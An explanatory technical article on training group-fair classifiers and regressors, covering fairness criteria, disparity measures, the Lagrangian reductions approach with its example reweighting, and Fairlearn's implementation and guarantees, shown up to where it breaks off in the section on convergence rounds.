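# Reductions and convex penalties for group-fair classification and regression

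## Group fairness as a constrained learning problem

A machine learning model is group-fair when its decisions, or its errors, are similar across groups of people who differ in an attribute such as race or sex. Methods that build in group fairness during training usually start from a constrained optimisation problem, in which the model must make as few errors as possible while keeping differences in outcomes between groups within a set limit.

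*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) uses lending as an example. A bank has records of past borrowers. Each record holds features X (income, payment history, loan amount), a label Y (1 if the person repaid, 0 if not) and a protected attribute A (here race), which defines the groups the bank should treat fairly. The bank wants a classifier h that maps an applicant's features to 1 (approve) or 0 (refuse). Ordinary training searches a set of candidates, such as linear rules or decision trees, for the one with the lowest average loss on the records. The loss is a number that grows with the size of the mistake. For yes/no decisions, the simplest loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, and its average is the error rate, err(h) = P(h(X) ≠ Y).

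This objective ignores A. Large groups count more in the average than small ones, so a model can have a low error rate overall but a high one on a minority group. Deleting race from the features helps little, because other features can reveal it, as zip code often does. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call such features redundant encodings and conclude that "fairness through unawareness" is ineffective. The criteria below therefore constrain the model's outputs.

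### The criteria

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires predictions to be statistically independent of the protected attribute:

P(h(X) = 1 | A = a) = P(h(X) = 1) for every group a.

In the example, demographic parity requires every group to have the same approval rate. It allows a bank to pick borrowers carefully in one group and at random in another, as long as the rates match, and it rules out even a perfect predictor when the groups repay at different rates. Hardt and colleagues regard both as serious flaws. The case for demographic parity is strongest where the labels are suspect. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, part of the documentation of a Python library for fairness assessment, suggests it for data with known biases.

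Equalized odds requires independence among people with the same true label:

P(h(X) = 1 | A = a, Y = y) = P(h(X) = 1 | Y = y) for every group a and for y = 0 and y = 1.

Equalized odds equalises the true positive rate (the share of good borrowers whom the bank approves) across groups for y = 1, and the false positive rate (the share of defaulters whom it approves) for y = 0. It allows a perfect predictor but forbids the model to use group membership as a stand-in for the label. The criterion was part of the dispute over COMPAS, a tool for assessing the risk posed by defendants before trial. Oneto and Chiappa (2020) report in *Fairness in Machine Learning* that ProPublica found false positive rates of 44.9% for black defendants and 23.5% for white defendants, and false negative rates of 28.0% and 47.7%, respectively.

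Equal opportunity keeps only the half of equalized odds that concerns y = 1:

P(h(X) = 1 | A = a, Y = 1) = P(h(X) = 1 | Y = 1) for every group a.

Equal opportunity requires the same approval rate for good borrowers in every group but allows false positive rates to differ. Both equal opportunity and equalized odds treat the label as correct. Oneto and Chiappa point out that if past discrimination shaped the label, a model that perfectly reproduces it satisfies equalized odds and perpetuates the discrimination.

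A bank cannot in general have demographic parity and equalized odds together. Del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes (2020), in *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning*, give a short derivation. Under equalized odds both groups share one true positive rate (TPR) and one false positive rate (FPR). A group in which a fraction b repays then has the approval rate b·TPR + (1 − b)·FPR. Subtracting one group's rate from the other's gives

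gap in approval rates = (b₁ − b₀) · (TPR − FPR).

Suppose 80% of one group and 60% of the other repay, and in both groups the model approves 90% of good borrowers and 30% of defaulters. The approval rates are then 78% and 66%, a gap of 12 points. If the error rates stay equal across groups, the gap closes only if the groups repay at the same rate or the model approves defaulters as often as good borrowers, which would make its decisions useless for predicting repayment. Someone therefore has to choose between equal approval rates and equal error rates before training starts.

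Many lenders want a score f(X) between 0 and 1 rather than a decision, and set the cut-off themselves. Demographic parity then has to hold for the whole distribution of scores:

P(f(X) ≥ z | A = a) = P(f(X) ≥ z) for every group a and every cut-off z.

Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019), who use this definition in *Fair Regression*, note that any yes/no rule obtained by thresholding such a score also satisfies demographic parity. KS disparity measures the departure from it. Write F_a(t) for the share of group a with a score of at most t. KS disparity is the largest vertical gap between two groups' curves, known in statistics as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance:

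KS disparity = the maximum over all pairs of groups a, b and all t of |F_a(t) − F_b(t)|.

A limit of 0.10 on KS disparity means that no cut-off can separate two groups' approval rates by more than 10 percentage points. This is much stricter than limiting the difference in average scores. If everyone in one group scores 0.5, while half of the other group scores 0 and half scores 1, the averages are equal but the KS disparity is 0.5. The limit still allows scores to be far more accurate for one group than for another.

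Bounded group loss concerns the quality of predictions and leaves their distribution alone. For a loss function ℓ and a level ζ it requires

E[ℓ(Y, f(X)) | A = a] ≤ ζ for every group a.

Bounded group loss requires each group's average loss to be at most ζ, but allows losses to differ below that limit. A model could satisfy an equal-loss rule by making worse predictions for the groups it serves well, but doing so would not help it satisfy bounded group loss. If no available model meets the limit for some group, Agarwal and colleagues take this as a sign that the group needs more data or more informative features.

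### Measuring disparity

A model trained on a finite sample usually can't be expected to achieve exact equality, so in practice one measures the disparity (the amount by which the model violates the criterion) and limits it. Two common measures are the gap between groups and the largest deviation of any group from the overall rate, and they can give different values for the same model and data. Suppose two groups make up 25% and 75% of applicants and have approval rates of 30% and 50%. The gap between the groups is 20 points. The overall approval rate is 0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × 50 = 45%, so the largest deviation from it is 15 points, for the smaller group.

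With two groups, each group's deviation from the overall rate equals the gap multiplied by the other group's share of the population. The 20-point gap therefore becomes a deviation of 10 points for groups of equal size, and 19 points for a minority of 5%. With more than two groups, this formula no longer applies, but if every group lies within ε of the overall rate, no two groups differ by more than 2ε.

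Both conventions are widely used. Fairlearn offers both and compares groups with each other by default. The two reductions papers by Agarwal and colleagues, one on classification and one on regression, constrain each group's difference from the whole population. A slack of 0.10 in the regression paper therefore allows a KS disparity of up to 0.20 between two groups. *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2020) and *Distributionally Fair Stochastic Optimization using Wasserstein Distance* (2024) compare pairs of groups.

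Equalized odds involves two rates, so measuring violations also requires choosing how to combine two gaps into one number. Fairlearn reports the larger gap, which is 21.4 points for the COMPAS figures. The definition in Oneto and Chiappa averages over both labels and all ordered pairs of groups, including each group paired with itself, which gives about 10 points for the same figures. Some papers report ratios instead of differences, so approval rates of 30% and 50% give a ratio of 0.6. Published disparities based on different measures cannot be compared directly, even when the papers use the same data set and name the same criterion.

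### Limits, prices and the frontier

With a criterion and a measure in hand, the bank's problem becomes

minimise err(h) subject to disparity(h) ≤ ε.

The inequality is a fairness constraint, a hard limit that the trained model must meet. The penalised form drops the limit and charges for disparity instead:

minimise err(h) + λ · disparity(h).

The added term is a fairness penalty, and its weight λ sets the most extra error the bank will accept per unit of disparity removed. At λ = 0.5, that is half a point of error for each point of disparity. A user can state the target directly by setting ε, but finding a λ that meets it requires training, checking the resulting disparity and trying again.

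Lagrange multipliers connect the two forms. A Lagrange multiplier is the price per unit of violation of a constraint, and the Lagrangian adds the bill to the objective:

L(h, λ) = err(h) + λ · (disparity(h) − ε), with λ ≥ 0.

For a fixed λ, the term −λε is constant, so minimising L over h is the penalised problem. The constrained problem corresponds to minimising L against an opponent who sees h and then picks λ to maximise L. If h exceeds the limit, the opponent can increase L without bound by increasing λ. Otherwise, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which makes L equal to the error. Minimising against this opponent therefore gives the most accurate model within the limit. Each constraint has its own multiplier. Demographic parity across k groups needs 2k multipliers, because each group's rate can be too high or too low.

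As ε varies, the solutions trace the accuracy–fairness frontier: the models from which one can lower disparity only by accepting more error. (Economists call such points Pareto-optimal.) Varying λ does not always trace the whole of it. Suppose a bank has only three candidate models:

| Model | Error | Disparity |
|---|---|---|
| P | 10% | 20 points |
| Q | 20% | 0 points |
| R | 16% | 10 points |

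With a limit of 10 points, the bank should use R. But no λ selects R, because R beats P only when λ is above 0.6 and beats Q only when λ is below 0.4. Boyd and Vandenberghe's lecture slides for *Convex Optimization* give the general result. Minimising a sum with positive weights always yields a frontier point. The converse, that every frontier point has suitable weights, requires the set of attainable combinations to be convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

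Choosing between models at random produces the missing trade-offs between error and disparity. If the bank tosses a fair coin for each applicant and applies P or Q accordingly, the expected error is 15% and the disparity is 10 points, which beats R. A randomised predictor of this kind is a set of models, each with a probability of being drawn, and the system draws one model for each prediction. Agarwal and colleagues extend their search to randomised predictors because these offer better trade-offs than single models can.

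### Why yes/no decisions make the problem hard

Convexity also decides whether a computer can solve the problem reliably. A function g is convex if

g(θu + (1 − θ)v) ≤ θ·g(u) + (1 − θ)·g(v) for all u, v and all θ between 0 and 1,

so that a straight line between two points on its graph never dips below the graph. A minimisation problem with "at most" constraints is convex if the objective and all the constraint functions are. Efficient and dependable algorithms exist for convex problems. For the rest, in the account of Boyd and Vandenberghe, methods involve some compromise, such as very long computation or no assurance of finding the best solution.

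Yes/no decisions make the learning problem non-convex. Consider a rule with a single weight w that approves an applicant with feature x when w·x > 0. For an applicant with x = 1, the decision is 0 at w = −1 and 1 at w = 3. Convexity would require a value of at most 0.5 at the midpoint, w = 1, but the decision there is 1. A group's approval rate is an average of such step functions. As Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) observe in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, it changes only when an applicant crosses the decision boundary. Everywhere else its gradient is zero, so gradient-based algorithms cannot use it to update the weights. The error rate is also a step function, so both the objective and the constraint are non-convex.

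The difficulty is inherent in the problem. Del Barrio and colleagues cite a proof that matching false positive and false negative rates across groups can take exponential time in the worst case, even for linear predictors with a convex loss. This makes it appealing to optimise a surrogate, an easier and usually convex function that stands in for the quantity of interest. Bounded group loss can avoid the problem because, with squared loss and a linear model, each group's average loss is already convex in the weights, so putting an upper limit on it gives a convex constraint.

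### When the protected attribute comes in

Fairness methods fall into three groups according to when they act. Pre-processing changes the training data before an ordinary algorithm uses them. In-processing changes the training itself, through the objective, the constraints or the way the algorithm is called. Post-processing adjusts the outputs of a trained model to reduce disparity. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) still uses this division and credits in-processing with generally the best trade-offs between fairness and accuracy. Reductions and convex methods are both in-processing.

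An in-processing method needs the protected attribute A for the training records to compute the disparity, but the finished model need not use A. The post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues sets thresholds for each group, so it needs each applicant's A at prediction time, when the bank may not have it or the law may bar its use.

Withholding A at prediction can reduce accuracy and lead a classifier to rely on traits correlated with A. Lipton and colleagues prove that, for given approval rates in each group, the most accurate rule ranks people by their probability of a positive label and applies a separate threshold to each group. A rule that does not use group membership is at best equally accurate. They also built a synthetic hiring data set in which past hiring depended only on work experience, men had more experience on average, and women tended to have longer hair. A classifier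 trained for parity without access to sex at prediction put weight on hair length. It rejected some short-haired women whom the unconstrained classifier would have accepted, and helped some long-haired men. Accuracy and disparity figures from models that use A at prediction are therefore not a fair benchmark for models that do not.

There are two strategies for solving the constrained problem. Reductions keep the yes/no decisions and repeatedly run a base learner on reweighted data, updating the Lagrange multipliers between runs. The base learner is an ordinary training algorithm that does not account for fairness. Convex methods replace the error and the disparity with convex surrogates and solve a single optimisation problem, with fairness as a penalty or a constraint.

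## How the reduction turns fairness into example weights

In their 2018 paper on classification, Agarwal and colleagues change the weight of each loan record (and sometimes its label) between runs of the base learner, then combine the resulting classifiers into a randomised predictor. The weights come from Lagrange multipliers, one for each fairness constraint. This works only if the constraints are linear in certain averages.

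### Criteria as linear inequalities

The paper covers every criterion that fits the form

Mμ(h) ≤ c.

Here μ(h) is a list of averages that depend on the classifier h, M is a matrix of fixed coefficients that combines them, and c is a list of limits. Each average has the form

μ_j(h) = E[g_j(X, A, Y, h(X)) | S_j].

The function g_j takes values between 0 and 1 and may depend on the prediction. The event S_j picks out the people to average over, and it must not depend on h.

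For demographic parity, g_j is just the decision h(X). With two groups, a and b, the averages are the groups' approval rates μ_a and μ_b and the overall rate μ_*. An equality such as μ_a = μ_* amounts to two inequalities, so M has four rows:

| Constraint | μ_a | μ_b | μ_* | What it limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a, +) | 1 | 0 | −1 | a's rate above the overall rate |
| (a, −) | −1 | 0 | 1 | a's rate below the overall rate |
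| (b, +) | 0 | 1 | −1 | b's rate above the overall rate |
| (b, −) | 0 | −1 | 1 | b's rate below the overall rate |

In the earlier example, group a makes up 25% of applicants and has an approval rate of 30%, group b makes up 75% and has a rate of 50%, and the overall rate is 45%. The four rows have values of −0.15, 0.15, 0.05 and −0.05. With a limit of 0.10 in every row, the classifier violates only the (a, −) constraint, by 0.05. Each row has its own limit, so the bank could also allow a larger deviation in one direction than in the other.

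Equalized odds uses the same rows once for people who repaid and once for people who defaulted, which gives 4k constraints for k groups. Equal opportunity keeps only the rows for people who repaid. Equalising overall error rates means setting g_j to 1 when h(X) ≠ Y and to 0 otherwise. Limits on ratios can also be written as linear constraints. The formulation in Fairlearn's *Mitigation* lets a user require each group's rate to lie between r and 1/r times the overall rate. Multiplying out gives r·μ_a − μ_* ≤ 0 and r·μ_* − μ_a ≤ 0. At r = 0.8 the example fails the second inequality, since 0.8 × 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.06.

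The reduction does not cover calibration or predictive parity, because each averages over a set of people that depends on the classifier, which Agarwal and colleagues rule out. Predictive parity requires that the same share of approved applicants repay in every group, so the average is over people with h(X) = 1. Calibration requires that, among people with a given score, the share who repay match that score in every group.

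An example with randomised predictors shows what goes wrong. Suppose one classifier approves 10 members of a group, of whom 9 repay, and another approves 90, of whom 45 repay. The repayment rates among approved applicants are 90% and 50%. If the bank tosses a fair coin for each applicant to choose between the classifiers, it approves 50 people on average, of whom 27 repay. That is 54%, well short of the 70% halfway between the two rates. Approval rates behave better because the size of the group is fixed: a fair coin between approval rates of 10% and 90% gives exactly 50%. In general, if Q is a randomised predictor that uses classifier h with probability Q(h), then

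μ(Q) = Σ_h Q(h)·μ(h), and likewise err(Q) = Σ_h Q(h)·err(h).

A user can also stack the rows of several criteria into one matrix, but the paper's guarantees are vacuous if the criteria contradict each other.

### The two-player game

With one multiplier λ_k ≥ 0 for each constraint k, the Lagrangian is

L(Q, λ) = err(Q) + Σ_k λ_k·v_k(Q),

where v_k(Q) is the k-th entry of Mμ(Q) − c. It is positive when Q breaks the constraint and negative when Q has room to spare. In training, the error and the averages come from the records, and the limits in c include a little extra slack for sampling error.

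Agarwal and colleagues treat the Lagrangian L as the objective of a two-player game. The Q-player chooses the predictor to minimise L, and the λ-player chooses the multipliers to maximise it. The procedure looks for a saddle point, a pair of choices at which neither player can do better by changing only their own. To make the search manageable, they require the multipliers to add up to at most B. Both players then choose from convex, bounded sets, and L is linear in each player's choice. Under these conditions a saddle point exists, and the value of the game is the same whichever player moves first. The argument requires randomised predictors, because without them the Q-player's set would not be convex.

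Of the three candidate models in the earlier table, one has 10% error and 20 points of disparity, another has 20% error and no disparity, and the bank allows 10 points. While the multiplier is below 0.5, the Q-player's best reply is the more accurate model, which exceeds the limit by 10 points, so the λ-player raises the multiplier. Above 0.5, the best reply is the model without disparity, which is 10 points inside the limit, so the λ-player lowers the multiplier again. The multiplier ends up hovering around 0.5 while the Q-player's replies alternate between the two models.

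The reply in each round either breaks the limit or gives up more accuracy than the limit requires. But over many rounds each model appears about half the time, so averaging the rounds gives the coin toss from the earlier example, which meets the limit exactly.

Agarwal and colleagues use a 1996 result by Freund and Schapire to show that averaging works in general. If one player uses a no-regret strategy, which in the long run does almost as well on average as the best fixed choice in hindsight, and the other always gives the best reply, the average play of both approaches a saddle point. For the λ-player, they use exponentiated gradient, which scales each multiplier by a factor that grows with the violation and then rescales them all.

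### The algorithm

The inputs are the training records, the constraints, the bound B, an accuracy ν and a learning rate η. The algorithm keeps a running score θ_k for each constraint.

1. Set every θ_k to 0.
2. Turn the scores into multipliers: λ_k = B·exp(θ_k) / (1 + Σ_j exp(θ_j)), where the sum runs over all constraints.
3. Call the base learner to find the classifier h_t with the lowest Lagrangian at these multipliers.
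4. Average the play so far. The predictor Q̂ gives each of h_1, …, h_t the probability 1/t, and λ̂ is the mean of the t sets of multipliers.
5. Compute how much each player could still gain by abandoning the average. The λ-player's best reply to Q̂ is to set all multipliers to 0 if every constraint holds, and otherwise to put the whole of B on the constraint with the largest violation. The Q-player's best reply to λ̂ takes another call to the base learner.
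6. If neither player could gain more than ν, stop and return Q̂ (together with λ̂).
7. Otherwise add η·v_k(h_t) to each θ_k and go back to step 2.

The 1 in the denominator of step 2 acts as an extra constraint that no classifier violates. It takes the part of B not assigned to the real constraints, so their multipliers can all shrink when every constraint is satisfied with slack.

B limits the penalty for violating the fairness constraints. If the best reply to Q̂ is to put all of B on one constraint, a violation of 0.01 adds 0.01·B to the Lagrangian. With a small B, the Q-player may accept a violation if the gain in accuracy outweighs the penalty. A larger B enforces the constraints more tightly but can require more rounds, as can a smaller ν. The next section gives the exact bounds.

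### From multipliers to costs

The reduction happens in step 3, which turns the search for the best reply into cost-sensitive classification, where each example has its own cost for each possible prediction. Predicting 0 for example i has cost C⁰_i, predicting 1 has cost C¹_i, and the base learner looks for the classifier h with the lowest total cost.

For demographic parity, the two constraints on each group collapse into one signed multiplier, λ_a = λ_(a,+) − λ_(a,−). It is positive when the λ-player wants fewer approvals in group a and negative when it wants more. For a single classifier the Lagrangian becomes

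err(h) + Σ_a λ_a·(μ_a(h) − μ_*(h)) + a constant,

and the constant, which comes from the limits in c, has no influence on which h is best.

Now consider what one approval does to this expression. Let n be the number of records and p_a the share of them in group a. Approving one more person in group a raises μ_a by 1/(n·p_a), because the group has n·p_a members, and raises μ_* by 1/n. The overall rate appears in every group's term, so the approval adds λ_a/p_a − Σ_g λ_g to the fairness part of the Lagrangian, all divided by n, where the sum runs over all groups g. A mistake adds 1/n to the error. Multiplying everything by n gives the costs:

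C⁰_i = 1 if Y_i = 1, and 0 otherwise;

C¹_i = (1 if Y_i = 0, and 0 otherwise) + δ_a, where a is the person's group and δ_a = λ_a/p_a − Σ_g λ_g.

The term δ_a is a penalty added to every approval in group a, whether or not the person would repay. A negative δ_a rewards approval instead. Weighted by group size, these terms sum to zero, so the multipliers shift the penalty on approval from one group to another without changing its average.

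Many base learners accept weights and not costs, but the conversion is simple. Only the difference between the two costs of a record can influence the choice of h. The new label is therefore the cheaper prediction, and the weight is the amount that a wrong prediction would waste:

label = 1 if C⁰_i ≥ C¹_i, and 0 otherwise; weight = |C⁰_i − C¹_i|.

A person who repaid gets the weight |1 − δ_a|, and a person who defaulted gets |1 + δ_a|. The original labels don't change as long as δ_a stays between −1 and 1.

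Suppose again that groups a and b make up 25% and 75% of the data, and that λ_b = 0. At λ_a = 0.1, the surcharge is 0.1/0.25 − 0.1 = 0.3 in group a and 0 − 0.1 = −0.1 in group b. At λ_a = 0.4, the surcharges are 1.2 and −0.4.

| Multiplier | Group | Surcharge | People who repaid | People who defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ_a = 0.1 | a | 0.3 | label 1, weight 0.7 | label 0, weight 1.3 |
| λ_a = 0.1 | b | −0.1 | label 1, weight 1.1 | label 0, weight 0.9 |
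| λ_a = 0.4 | a | 1.2 | label 0, weight 0.2 | label 0, weight 2.2 |
| λ_a = 0.4 | b | −0.4 | label 1, weight 1.4 | label 0, weight 0.6 |

At the lower multiplier, the reduction changes only the weights in group a, so approving a defaulter counts more heavily as an error and refusing a good borrower counts less. At the higher one, approving a good borrower from group a adds 1.2 to the training loss and refusing the same person adds 1, so the reduction relabels a's positives as negatives. Every record in group a then has the label 0, and a flexible base learner that can tell the groups apart would refuse all of group a. Nobody would want that classifier as a finished model, but it can still be useful as one component of the average.

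Labels flip at a smaller multiplier in small groups, because each approval changes the group's approval rate more. For a group that makes up 5% of the data, a multiplier of 0.1 produces a surcharge of 0.1/0.05 − 0.1 = 1.9, which is enough to flip the label of every member who repaid.

### One round with numbers

The example with approval rates of 30% and 50% shows how the multipliers and weights change. The limit is 0.10 in every row, and η and B are both 1 to keep the numbers small.

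In the first round all scores are 0, so each of the four multipliers is 1/5. The plus and minus multipliers cancel within each group, every surcharge is zero, and the base learner trains on the original records with equal weights. The first classifier is therefore the one that the bank would have got without any fairness constraint. Suppose that it has the approval rates of 30% and 50%. Subtracting the limit from the four row values gives the new scores:

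| Constraint | Score θ | New multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| (a, +) | −0.25 | 0.168 |
| (a, −) | 0.05 | 0.226 |
| (b, +) | −0.05 | 0.205 |
| (b, −) | −0.15 | 0.185 |

The signed multipliers are now about −0.059 for group a and 0.020 for group b. They subtract 0.20 from the loss for each approval in group a and add 0.07 in group b. In the second run, positives and negatives therefore weigh 1.20 and 0.80 in group a, and 0.93 and 1.07 in group b. Group b's weights changed even though both of its constraints held, partly because the overall rate appears in both groups' constraints and partly because b's rate was closer to its upper limit than to its lower one.

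If the second classifier still approves too few people in group a, the scores move further in the same direction and the discount grows. If it approves too many, the scores start to move back. The protected attribute affects training only through these weights and labels, unless the bank also includes it as a feature.

### Costs for equalized odds

Equalized odds has a signed multiplier for each combination of group and label, and the surcharge depends on both. For a person in group a with label y it is

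δ_(a,y) = λ_(a,y)/p_(a,y) − Σ_g λ_(g,y)/p_(*,y),

where p_(a,y) is the share of all records with group a and label y, and p_(*,y) is the share of all records with label y. As before, C⁰_i is 1 for people who repaid and 0 for people who defaulted, and C¹_i is the ordinary cost of a mistake plus the surcharge.

Equal opportunity uses only the multipliers for people who repaid. Suppose 60% of group a and 80% of group b repaid. These good borrowers make up 15% and 60% of all records, or 75% together. If the classifier approves too few of a's good borrowers, the λ-player might arrive at λ_(a,1) = −0.06 with all other multipliers at zero. The surcharge is then −0.06/0.15 + 0.06/0.75 = −0.32 for a's good borrowers and 0.06/0.75 = 0.08 for b's. The weights of good borrowers become 1.32 in a and 0.92 in b, while defaulters in both groups keep the weight 1. Demographic parity could not produce these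 weights, because its surcharge applies to everyone in a group and so moves the weights of good borrowers and defaulters in opposite directions.

### Grid search

A randomised predictor can be awkward to deploy. Two applicants with identical records may get different decisions, and the bank has to store every classifier in the mix. Agarwal and colleagues offer a simpler reduction, grid search, for situations that call for a single model, even if it is less accurate or less fair. At the saddle point, the Q-player mixes only classifiers that are best replies to the final multipliers, so if those multipliers were known, a single call to the base learner would recover one of these classifiers. Because they are not known in advance, grid search tries many values, trains one classifier for each, and keeps the one with the preferred balance of error and disparity.

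With two groups and demographic parity, the grid needs only one dimension. The surcharges satisfy p_a·δ_a + p_b·δ_b = 0, so choosing δ_a fixes δ_b. If group a makes up 25% of the data and group b 75%, a surcharge of 0.3 in a means a surcharge of −0.1 in b. Setting λ_a = 0.1 and λ_b = 0 produces these surcharges, and so does setting λ_a = 0 and λ_b = −0.3, so searching over both multipliers would repeat training runs. For equalized odds, the same relation holds separately for people who repaid and people who defaulted, so the grid needs two dimensions.

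Kamiran and Calders' reweighting, an older pre-processing method, sets the weights in advance to remove the statistical dependence between the protected attribute and the label. Agarwal and colleagues note that these weights are a point on the grid for equalized odds, although Kamiran and Calders designed the method for demographic parity.

Each additional group adds one dimension to the grid for demographic parity and two for equalized odds. Agarwal and colleagues formed four groups in an income data set by combining sex with race (white or non-white). The grid would have needed three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalized odds, and they judged that both would take too much computation. Ten values per dimension would require 1,000 and 1,000,000 training runs, compared with 10 and 100 for two groups. Exponentiated gradient needs no grid because it adjusts all the multipliers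 at once, using the violations it has just measured.

Even a fine grid misses the trade-offs that only a randomised predictor can reach, such as the one the coin toss achieves in the three-model example.

### The implementation in Fairlearn

Fairlearn, which began at Microsoft Research, implements both reductions, the game as the class `ExponentiatedGradient` and the grid as `GridSearch`. Both classes take a base learner and a constraint object. The base learner needs a `predict` method and a `fit` method that accepts example weights, as most classifiers in the Python library scikit-learn have. The latest release listed in Fairlearn's *Frequently asked questions* is version 0.14.0, from June 2026.

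The constraint object's `gamma` method computes the constraint values for a given classifier, and its `signed_weights` method turns the current multipliers into signed weights, using the cost formulas of the 2018 paper. The sign gives the new label and the absolute value gives the weight. According to Fairlearn's *Mitigations*, the available criteria are demographic parity, equalized odds, equal true positive rates, equal false positive rates, equal error rates and bounded group loss. Only bounded group loss works for classification into more than two classes.

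The main settings and their defaults are these:

| Where | Setting | Default | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity constraint | `difference_bound` | 0.01 | largest deviation from the overall rate |
| `ExponentiatedGradient` | `eps` | 0.01 | determines the bound B |
| `ExponentiatedGradient` | `nu` | automatic | the accuracy ν at which the algorithm stops |
| `ExponentiatedGradient` | `max_iter` | 50 | maximum number of iterations |
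| `ExponentiatedGradient` | `eta0` | 2.0 | initial learning rate |
| `GridSearch` | `grid_size` | 10 | number of multiplier settings to try |
| `GridSearch` | `grid_limit` | 2.0 | largest multiplier in the grid |
| `GridSearch` | `constraint_weight` | 0.5 | weight of disparity in choosing the final model |

Fairlearn's documentation still describes `eps` as the allowed violation, but since version 0.5.0 the library has used it only to set the bound on the multipliers. A bank that wants to allow deviations of 5 percentage points has to set `difference_bound` to 0.05. The automatic value of `nu` reflects the statistical uncertainty in the measured error rate, because optimising more finely than that has little benefit.

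Fairlearn also chooses the probabilities differently from the published algorithm. The published algorithm gives every classifier found so far the same probability, 1/t, so the influence of a poor early classifier shrinks only slowly. By default, after each step, Fairlearn solves directly for the saddle point among all mixtures of the classifiers found so far. In the example with three models, this would give the half-and-half mixture as soon as the base learner had returned both models in it.

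This helps keep the number of training runs manageable. IBM's toolkit AIF360 offers the same reduction through Fairlearn's code, and its notebook *demo exponentiated gradient reduction sklearn.ipynb* shows 29 calls to the base learner in a run with `max_iter` set to 50.

The fitted model stores its classifiers and their probabilities, and `predict` makes the random draw. Users who need reproducible output can fix the random seed. They can also read the stored probabilities, for example to calculate an applicant's overall chance of approval.

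`GridSearch` returns a single model and adds no randomness. It picks the model with the lowest weighted sum of error and constraint violation, with equal weights by default. It has accepted more than two groups since version 0.4.6, but the default of ten settings then covers the grid very sparsely. With four groups, demographic parity requires a three-dimensional grid, so ten settings amount to about two per dimension.

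*BiMi Sheets* (Defrance, Bied and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the documentation of fairness tools and found no clear statement of which kinds of protected attribute Fairlearn's reductions could handle. According to the current documentation, all of Fairlearn's mitigation methods support attributes with more than two values and several attributes at once.

Users can also add control features, which divide the data into strata so that the constraint applies within each one. A lender could, for instance, require equal approval rates across groups among applicants with similar incomes, while allowing rates to differ between income levels. Fairlearn's documentation advises caution because past discrimination may have shaped the control feature. If one group has lower incomes for that reason, the groups' approval rates can match at every income level and still differ widely overall.

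## What the reduction guarantees, and how it has been tested and extended

Agarwal and colleagues prove bounds on how far the output of exponentiated gradient can fall short of the best fair predictor, and on how many rounds the algorithm needs. Both bounds assume that the base learner finds the best classifier every time.

### Error and violation

The algorithm stops when neither player could gain more than ν by changing strategy, and the first bounds follow from this rule. Let Q̂ and λ̂ be the averages the algorithm returns. Let V be the largest amount by which Q̂ exceeds a limit on the training data (0 if it meets them all), and let Q be any randomised predictor that meets these limits.

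1. The Q-player could gain at most ν by switching to Q, so L(Q̂, λ̂) ≤ L(Q, λ̂) + ν. Since Q violates nothing, its Lagrangian is at most err(Q), and therefore L(Q̂, λ̂) ≤ err(Q) + ν.
2. The λ-player could gain at most ν by putting the whole of B on the largest violation, so L(Q̂, λ̂) ≥ err(Q̂) + B·V − ν.

Together these give

err(Q̂) + B·V ≤ err(Q) + 2ν.

The training error of Q̂ is therefore at most 2ν above that of the best fair predictor. Two error rates can differ by at most 1, so the largest violation is at most (1 + 2ν)/B. For example, at ν = 0.01 and B = 100, the training error of Q̂ is at most 2 percentage points above that of the best fair predictor, and the largest violation is at most 0.0102.

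The 1 in the bound (1 + 2ν)/B is usually far too pessimistic. It stands in for err(Q) − err(Q̂). When Q is the best fair predictor, this difference is at most the increase in training error caused by the fairness limits. If that increase is 3 percentage points, then with ν = 0.01 and B = 100 the bound becomes (0.03 + 0.02)/100 = 0.0005.

A bank cares about future applicants, so the full guarantee adds terms for sampling error. Let Q* be the most accurate randomised predictor, among mixtures of the candidate classifiers, that meets the limits c on the whole population. With high probability,

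err(Q̂) ≤ err(Q*) + 2ν + Õ(n^−α), and

row k of Mμ(Q̂) ≤ c_k + (1 + 2ν)/B + Σ_j |M_kj|·Õ(n_j^−α) for every constraint k.

Here n is the number of training records, n_j is the number that enter the j-th average, and Õ omits constants and logarithmic factors. The exponent α depends on the set of candidate classifiers. For most common sets, including linear rules with bounded weights and neural networks, α is 1/2. Quadrupling the data then halves the sampling terms.

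### Why small groups have the loosest guarantee

The sampling term for error depends on all n records, but the sampling term for fairness depends on the size of each group. For demographic parity, the constraint on group a compares an average over its n_a members with the overall average, so the fairness term shrinks like 1/√n_a + 1/√n. Collecting more records from other groups reduces only the 1/√n part.

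Suppose one group has 100 records and another has 10,000. If a fixed classifier approves half of each group, the measured approval rate varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points in the small group and 0.5 in the large one. The proven bound is looser still, because it has to hold for every candidate classifier at once. One of its terms is 4/√n_a, where n_a is the number of records in the group. This term is 0.04 for the large group but 0.4 for the small one, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing for a group of 100.

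Equalized odds divides the data further, by outcome as well as by group. If 5% of a bank's 10,000 records belong to a minority, that group has 500 members. If a fifth of them defaulted, the constraint on the minority's false positive rate is estimated from 100 people.

Under the theory, smaller groups also need more slack in their training limits. Without it, Q* might fail the limits on the training sample by chance, and the algorithm would then exclude it from the search. In practice, users tend to set one value for all groups. Agarwal and colleagues did so in their experiments, and Fairlearn's default is 0.01. The theoretical slack includes a term of 2/√n_a, which by itself exceeds 0.01 for any group of fewer than 40,000 people.

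### Rounds in theory and in practice

After t rounds with learning rate η, the most that either player could still gain is

ν_t ≤ B·log(|K| + 1)/(η·t) + η·ρ²·B.

|K| is the number of constraints, and ρ is the largest distance from a limit, in either direction, that any candidate classifier can have. The first term falls as the rounds accumulate. The second comes from the size of the steps and doesn't fall. Setting η = ν/(2ρ²B) makes the second term ν/2, and the first reaches ν/2 after

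4ρ²B²·log(|K| + 1)/ν² rounds.

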